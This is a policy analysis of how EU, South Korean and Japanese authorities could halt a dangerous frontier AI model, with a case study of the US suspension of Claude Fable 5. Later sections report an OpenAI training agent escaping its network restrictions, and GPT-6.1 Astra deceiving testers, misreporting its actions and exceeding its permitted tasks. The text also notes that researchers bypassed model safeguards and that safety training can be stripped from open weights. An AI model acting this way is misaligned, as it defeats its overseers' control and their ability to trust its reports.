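Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. The order covered only data processing, but OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users from ChatGPT. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it required. OpenAI improved its privacy notices, gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. The Garante fined OpenAI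 €15 million in December 2024, which the company challenged in court.

None of the Garante's conditions concerned what ChatGPT could help a criminal do. If the model had been able to plan an attack on a water supply, it would still have had that ability when it returned in April with a better privacy notice.

The DeepSeek order came faster. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they kept it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

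Italy's data protection authority would find it harder to repeat its ChatGPT order today. In 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each country's authority could act on its own. OpenAI has run its European service through an Irish company since February 2024, which makes Ireland's authority the lead regulator. Another country's authority can still impose an emergency measure on its own territory under Article 66 of the GDPR for up to three months. In July 2023 Norway's authority used this power to ban Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, later had the ban extended across the European Economic Area.

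Data-protection law might also apply to the model itself. In a December 2024 opinion, the same board said that if a developer had trained a model on unlawfully processed personal data, an authority could in some cases order it to delete the model. Requests under the AI Act do not extend to deletion. Such an order would have to be proportionate, and an authority would normally consider milder remedies first, such as removing the data or filtering the output.

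### Could a regulator use data protection as a pretext?

Almost every frontier model was trained on web pages containing a lot of personal data, so a determined authority could often find a breach of data protection law to allege. It might be tempted to do so if it thought a model was dangerous and had no better law to use against it.

The Garante came close to using data protection in this way in February 2023, when it stopped Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend, from processing Italian users' data. Its concern that the chatbot could harm children and emotionally fragile people gave it a reason to act quickly, but it still needed breaches of data protection law. The breaches it relied on were the lack of a valid basis for processing children's data and poor information for users.

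An authority that used another law as a pretext for stopping a model would risk losing in court. Judges can annul a decision if an authority used its power for a purpose other than the one lawmakers intended, though the company would have to prove that motive. The authority would be on safer ground if there were a genuine breach, but its order would have to be proportionate to that breach. If a model's only fault was an unclear privacy notice, a court would not accept an indefinite ban, even if the authority was worried about the model's threat to water supplies.

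### Did South Korea order DeepSeek to stop?

DeepSeek voluntarily suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025, after the country's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that it suspend the app while it fixed its privacy practices. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the commission as having "announced a temporary suspension", which could be misread as an order.

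DeepSeek had already admitted paying too little attention to Korean law when it launched the service. On 15 February it withdrew the app from Korean app stores, but people who had installed it could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Several Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own computers, which any employer can do without a special law.

The privacy commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the questions they typed, to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. It recommended that the company delete the transferred questions and give its transfers a proper legal basis. New downloads resumed on 28 April.

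If DeepSeek had refused, the privacy commission could have used Article 64 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, which lets it order a company that has broken the Act to stop the violation or temporarily suspend its processing of personal data. Like the science ministry's order under the AI Basic Act, this power depends on a violation. But a company that breaches data-protection law can also face a surcharge based on its sales, which would worry a frontier developer far more than the AI Basic Act's fine of about $20,000.

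The privacy commission could not have issued its recommendation or an order merely because DeepSeek was dangerous. If the company had collected data lawfully, the commission would have had no reason to interfere, even if the model helped people write malicious software.

### How has Japan's privacy regulator treated AI developers?

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission can issue binding orders, a power the country's AI law does not provide. The commission normally starts with guidance or a recommendation. If a company ignores a recommendation without good reason and serious harm to people's rights is imminent, the commission can order it to comply. In urgent cases it can issue an order without a prior recommendation. Disobeying an order is a crime, and a company can be fined up to 100 million yen (about $627,000).

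The regulator has used these powers to take websites offline. In July 2020 it ordered two sites that published the names and addresses of bankrupt people to stop. In January 2023 it filed a criminal complaint over a similar site whose operator had ignored its order.

It has been much gentler with AI developers. In June 2023 it warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data, such as people's medical histories, without their consent. It also asked OpenAI to explain in Japanese why the company used personal data, and said it might take further steps. In February 2025 it told the public that DeepSeek stored data on servers in China, where the data was subject to Chinese law, and left people to decide whether to use the service.

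This restraint may be due more to the cases than to the regulator, since OpenAI had reason to cooperate and a clear warning let users protect themselves from DeepSeek. The regulator would still need a breach of the privacy law before it could order either company to stop. It could act quickly against a model that published thousands of people's medical records, but not against one that helped an attacker poison a city's water while handling personal data properly.

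### Grok and the Digital Services Act

The Commission enforces the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms and search engines. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network, including the spread of sexual images of real people and of children (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

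The Commission also warned that it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service" (Law Society Gazette, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026). X had already announced changes to Grok, and urgency is harder for the Commission to prove when a company is already changing its service. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced neither interim measures nor a decision in the case.

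The Commission did issue an interim order about AI assistants under competition law, but that order kept them available. Meta had banned other companies' assistants from WhatsApp and then charged for access. The Commission ordered it to restore the earlier terms for up to three years, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The slow progress of the Grok case worries Suzanne Vergnolle. She notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok in these reports because it is part of X's service or a related system. Child abuse images are indisputably illegal, and she asks what anyone can expect in less clear cases if the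 Commission cannot enforce the law here. A dispute over a model's hacking ability would be less clear, because the Commission would first have to prove that the danger existed.

On paper, though, the DSA suits such a dispute better than data-protection law does. The largest services must assess and reduce systemic risks, which Peers says include foreseeable harm to public security and public health. A company that ignored a serious danger of this kind would breach the DSA even if it had handled data properly and hosted nothing illegal. These duties begin four months after the Commission designates a service, so they start to apply to ChatGPT in December 2026.

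The Commission would face several obstacles in using the DSA to halt ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT was designated as a search engine, so the duties don't extend to its other functions. Interim measures also require an apparent breach and a danger to the service's own users, and many victims of an attack would not be users. A company that had taken every reasonable precaution would have a good defence, however dangerous its chatbot remained.

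Under Article 36 of the DSA, the Commission can act without a breach in a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health across much of the EU. It can require the largest services to find out whether they are making the threat worse and to take measures against it. The Commission needs a recommendation from the board of national regulators, and the measures last at most three months, with one possible extension of up to three more. But the company chooses which measures to take, so OpenAI could respond with stronger filters, and the Commission could not require it to close the service.

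The DSA allows a temporary block on access, but Peers describes the threshold as very high. A national regulator must first have tried its other powers, and the infringement must be causing serious harm and amount to a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The regulator must then ask a court, which can normally block access for four weeks at a time. A block could work against a service that persistently spread terrorist instructions, but it would be much harder to use against a chatbot that occasionally gave a dangerous answer despite its developer's efforts to prevent it.

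### Telecoms and security law in South Korea

Several South Korean laws let the authorities interrupt an online service, and one of them allows an order on grounds of danger alone. Article 85 of the Telecommunications Business Act lets the science minister order telecommunications businesses to limit or stop their services in war, natural disaster or a comparable national emergency, or if one is likely. The Act classes many online service providers as telecommunications businesses, so a chatbot's developer might count as one.

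Lawmakers seem to have intended that power mainly to keep networks free for essential traffic in a disaster. A court would probably accept its use against a model attacking the power grid, but would be much less likely to accept that a worrying test result was comparable to a war.

Under the decree to South Korea's main law on information networks, the science ministry can also respond to a cyberattack by asking network operators and data centres to cut access routes that are spreading the intrusion or could spread it. If a hosted model's agents were breaking into Korean companies, the ministry could ask operators to block the servers the attacks came from. The request covers an incident and the connections involved in it, so the ministry could not use it to ban a model that has not yet attacked anyone.

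The same network law also prohibits several kinds of online information, including malicious programs and instructions for making guns or explosives. The media regulator can order services to remove such material, and Korean network operators block foreign sites that carry it. The law covers some of the dangers that governments fear from frontier models, but it was written for published information, so a developer could argue that a model's private answer to one user is not distribution.

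Korean courts have also resisted blocking a whole site over part of its content. In 2016 the authorities blocked North Korea Tech, a British journalist's website about technology in North Korea, on national security grounds. In 2017 the Seoul High Court held that the block was unlawful because only some of the site's material could justify it. The provider of a general chatbot that people mostly use for homework and office work would have an even stronger argument against a block.

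### Telecoms and security law in Japan

Blocking a foreign service would be hard in Japan because the constitution protects the secrecy of communications. An internet provider that checks which sites its customers visit in order to block one may be committing a crime. Providers have blocked child abuse images since 2011 under the criminal code's necessity defence, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act that averts a present danger and does no more harm than it prevents.

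In April 2018 the government asked providers to block three manga piracy sites on the same basis. Lawyers and consumer groups objected that lost sales were not a danger of that kind, and the government failed to agree on a law to settle the matter. An imminent attack on people's lives would fit the defence much better than piracy did. But the defence only protects a provider that chooses to block, and the government can't use it to order blocking.

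Japan's strongest power to act on grounds of danger comes from its active cyber defence legislation of May 2025, whose rules on neutralising attacks were due to take effect by late November 2026. The legislation allows specially designated police officers to act against a computer used in a cyberattack if leaving it alone could cause serious harm to life, health or property. They can order the computer's administrator to take measures such as deleting a program, or take those measures themselves. An independent commission normally has to approve the action first, and officers must consult the foreign minister before acting against a computer abroad. In the most serious cases, the prime minister can call on the armed forces.

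These officers could stop an AI agent that was attacking a Japanese hospital, even if the company running it had broken no AI rule. But they would be dealing only with the attack, so they would have no reason to stop the same model from answering other customers. The law also doesn't help when a developer is about to release a model that could carry out such an attack.

Japan's economic security law of 2022 allows earlier action but protects only certain buyers. Large operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, must notify the government before they install important equipment or software. The government can recommend changes, and then order them, if it sees a high risk that someone abroad could use the equipment to disrupt the service. The government could therefore keep a dangerous AI system out of a waterworks' control room, but an attacker could still use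 the same model through its website.

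## What would an order reach in practice?

A developer that obeys an order to halt a hosted model can cut off its users within hours. In June 2026 the United States forced a frontier developer to switch off its newest models for every customer in the world. A halt order can have that effect when the government can easily enforce it against the developer.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get US permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The restriction covered Anthropic's own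 foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code.

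Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks".

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The legal basis for using one here was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. Also, someone who sends Fable 5 a question never receives its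 weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. That argument is weak, according to the essay, because the department's rules do not treat the mere possibility of access to a technology as a release of it. One customer sued on 23 June. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the day it arrived, so the order stopped the model despite its doubtful legal basis.

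On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models for testing.

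Customers in the EU, South Korea and Japan lost access to Fable 5 without any decision by their own authorities. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

### How a developer cuts off a hosted model

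Each request to a hosted model specifies the model and identifies the customer, through either an account login or an API key, a secret string that the customer's software sends with the request. The developer's server checks both before it runs the model. To stop the model for everyone, the developer sets the server to reject requests for it. To stop it in one region, the developer must also work out where each customer is, for example from the billing address, phone number or internet address.

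Anthropic used the simpler method in June. New chats opened with another model, existing Fable 5 sessions ended in an error, and requests from customers' software failed, according to am.ee. All other Claude models kept working.

A Commission request or a Korean order to a developer would work fully only if the developer also got its resellers to act, because cloud companies resell frontier models to their own customers. Under US export controls, Anthropic also had to stop access through partner platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). When the controls ended, it reopened its own services first, and the cloud platforms followed.

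Products that other companies build on a model are harder to separate by region. Suppose a Canadian company sells a writing tool built on an American model. The model's developer sees the Canadian company's API key on every request, including those from users in Spain. To take the model off the EU market completely, the developer would have to make the Canadian company block its EU users, and do the same with thousands of other customers.

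An authority must also name the right versions in its order. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so an order that named only Fable 5 would have left Mythos 5, the less protected version, running. When journalists asked in September 2026 which model versions were available in the EU, the Commission declined to say, according to Cornelißen.

### Getting round a regional block

A user can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server in another country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT by tracking the hourly work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that bypass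 internet restrictions. The researchers did not see who was using ChatGPT, so some programmers may have recovered by switching to other tools.

Developers now have more ways to detect such users, but determined organisations still gain access. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but in September 2026 it said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

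The same article reports that American developers' defences against distillation have become more effective and have helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model. Monitoring customers' behaviour can evidently catch people whom a location check misses. But distillation is conspicuous because it takes enormous numbers of questions. Someone planning to sabotage a waterworks might need a few hundred, spread over several accounts, and would be much harder to notice.

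A regional block would therefore work best against ordinary users and companies, which have contracts to honour and little wish to break the law. It would slow a careless criminal, but a capable attacker could probably bypass it in an afternoon.

### What happens to businesses that built on the model?

Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days when they lost access to it, so few businesses can have depended on it. They could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model from the same developer. Switching would take more work for a company whose product had run on one model for a year, because another model may respond differently to the same instructions.

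Replacing a suspended model could take a lot of work. During the suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to find every internal tool, sales platform and automated program that could call the suspended models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Some tools adopt a developer's newest model automatically, so a company may depend on a model that nobody there chose. Before switching, the company may have to check its promises to customers, its data-handling rules and any regulations for its sector. A maker of medical software, for example, might have to test its product again.

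An authority can reduce this damage by giving customers time to switch. The US order took effect at once, whereas the Commission can set a date for a withdrawal it requests. However, attackers can also use the model during that time. A restriction could separate customers from attackers if the Commission asked the developer to close anonymous and new accounts immediately and let established business customers continue for a month.

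Switching off a model that is good at finding software flaws also takes it away from the people who repair them. Mythos 5's users were defenders, and they all lost access. The first US organisations got it back after two weeks, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners at the end of June.

### Why would the model keep running elsewhere?

The Commission's power under Article 93 covers the EU market, and a Korean order covers what a company does in South Korea or to people there. If an American developer withdrew its model from the EU, somebody in Brazil could still use it to plan an attack on a waterworks in Lisbon, but Portuguese engineers could not lawfully use it to look for weaknesses in their own system.

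The US order had worldwide effect partly by accident. It restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic could not check, so the company closed the models to everyone. A regional order would be much easier to follow without closing access worldwide, since developers already know most customers' billing addresses. A developer that received a Commission request would probably close access in the EU and keep selling the model elsewhere, unless it agreed that the model was dangerous or other governments made the same demand.

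The Commission might ask for a worldwide halt, but it would have trouble defending that in court, partly because the AI Act refers to the EU market. In a 2019 case about Google's search results, the Court of Justice held that EU law did not oblige the company to remove links from its sites worldwide, though the court did not rule out wider orders by national authorities.

Even a worldwide halt of one model may remove less danger than it seems to. In Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report, the models that reproduced the exploit included Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot, a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was not unusual. Even so, before a regulator stops a model, it should check whether an attacker could get the same help from another one.

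### Why can't a developer recall downloaded weights?

Downloaded weights run without contacting the developer or revealing their location. The developer can ask people to delete their copies but cannot force them to.

Copies of a model can spread within days once its weights are released. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on the 4chan message board for anyone to download. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, then took it down about a day later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Other users had already copied and reposted it.

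Modified versions appear just as fast. DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later the head of Hugging Face said developers had posted more than 500 modified versions on its site and users had downloaded them 2.5 million times. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because one person may download a file many times and never run it. Still, a regulator would have little time. In the invented water-treatment case, the Commission needed 21 days after the scientists' warning to make a request, even using its urgent procedure.

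Users of a published model can also avoid the developer's safeguards. Filters that check questions and answers run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded model comes without them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers some protection, but others can undo that training. In 2024 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, removed it from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. If the Commission asked the developer to reduce the risk, the developer could publish a safer version, but users would not have to switch to it.

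### What could authorities still do about public weights?

Removing a model from hosting websites could make its weights harder to find. Hugging Face has removed models on its own initiative. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from 4chan. An authority would find it harder to compel a removal, because Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers only the model's provider, and a website that hosts somebody else's model is not its provider.

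The Digital Services Act requires hosting services in the EU to deal with reports of illegal content, which it defines to include information connected with products or activities that break EU law. If a provider had refused a justified withdrawal request, an authority could argue that the posted weights were illegal content. Hugging Face could answer that no law bans the file itself.

The Commission took a similar route against "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent and have been banned by the AI Act since 2 December 2026. On the first day of the ban, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the apps' availability on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban gave the Commission a clear legal basis, but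 no EU law bans a general-purpose model for being good at hacking.

Removing a model from the main websites would not stop people from sharing it over file-sharing networks, which have no central owner. Removal would matter more for very large models, because few people can run them at home. The Business Times reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, has 750 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model of that size needs about 375 gigabytes of memory, or at least five graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Most users of such a model pay a cloud company to run it, and a regulator can contact that company. An attacker with money could still rent plain servers and install the model without telling the servers' owner.

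Authorities could also act against businesses that use the weights. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safety training takes a tiny fraction of that, so the Commission could not use Article 93 against the people most likely to make a public model more dangerous.

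Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. A developer that withdrew its model could add such an exclusion to its licence, and European companies that kept using the model might then take on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether this works for a model already on the market. Some common licences, such as Apache 2.0, also cannot be revoked for copies that people already have.

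South Korea's draft notice on the safety duty might cover more of the companies that modify a model. Japan's government could advise businesses to stop using the model, and banks and public bodies would probably comply. These steps would help keep a dangerous model out of legitimate products but would not stop an attacker who already had a copy.

### Models used only inside a foreign company

Outsiders usually learn about an internal model from its developer. On 20 September 2026 an agent that OpenAI was training to work offline got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI reported the incident on 25 September, and a regulator without its own staff inside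 the company could hardly have known sooner.

None of the three governments can enter a laboratory in California without the company's consent or help from American authorities. The Commission has the broadest rights to inspect models, but these cover models on the EU market, and the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Japan can write to the developer, and South Korea's law rarely covers work done abroad.

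An employee could warn the Commission through the AI Office's whistleblower channel, or a victim could report an attack, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Either report would inform the Commission but give it no control over the model. Its best leverage would be the developer's other products in Europe, because the company would want to avoid an investigation of them. But the Commission could act against those products only for a separate breach.

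The US government could reach further into Anthropic's operations. Its order barred foreign employees from accessing the two models, so it affected the company's internal work as well as its sales. According to Harvard Law Review, employees' direct use of the weights is probably a release of technology, so the order had a stronger legal basis for employees than for customers.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

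On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. No authority had ordered it to. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks and did not check back with the user. Mint adds that it sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

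Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that there was a trade-off. OpenAI had been trying to make its models give up less easily on hard tasks, and a more persistent model may be more likely to continue without permission.

OpenAI acted at the best time, before any customer depended on the model and while it held the only copy. None of the three governments could easily have done the same, since they had no right to see the test results before the launch. But OpenAI set the standard itself, judged its own tests and remained free to change its mind. Dropping one model also cost it less than halting its whole business would have. The company had released two other GPT-6 models the week before and said more were coming, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

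Government pressure short of an order had already affected an earlier OpenAI launch. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company would first offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the US administration had approved. OpenAI did this at the government's request but said, as NDTV Profit reports, that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". The request probably worked so well because the government had just shown that it could act against a company without warning, a threat that Japan's requests to OpenAI lack.

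### One dangerous model at four moments

Suppose an American company has trained a new frontier model and runs it on servers in the United States. Independent testers find that it gives serious help with cyberattacks on power companies, even with its filters on. The company started work on the model in 2026, has notified the Commission on time and uses enough computing power to pass the Korean threshold. The table shows the strongest step that each government could take under the law in force in December 2026.

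| Moment | European Union | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, in most cases | Nothing | Advice |
| Before release | Order, but only after an apparent breach and on a disputed legal basis; otherwise nothing | Nothing | Advice |
| On sale | Request backed by a fine | Order, if the developer has breached its safety duty; otherwise nothing | Advice |
| Weights public | Request backed by a fine | Order, on the same condition | Advice |

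The company notified the Commission on time, so the Commission lacks its most likely ground for an order before release. Once the model was on sale, the Commission could also try an interim order, but the same doubts about its legal basis would apply.

South Korea could issue its order only if the model also met the other two conditions for the safety duty and the case was grave enough for an exception to the grace period. A developer that refused would risk only a small fine. Japan could give its advice at any of the four moments if somebody told it about the model.

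The date a company publishes its weights matters more than any difference between the columns. If this company sold hosted access first and announced that it would release the weights a month later, it would already be a provider under EU law. The Commission could use that month to request a restriction that barred publication but let hosted access continue. This would burden the company and its customers far less than a withdrawal, and the Commission would not have to retrieve any copies.
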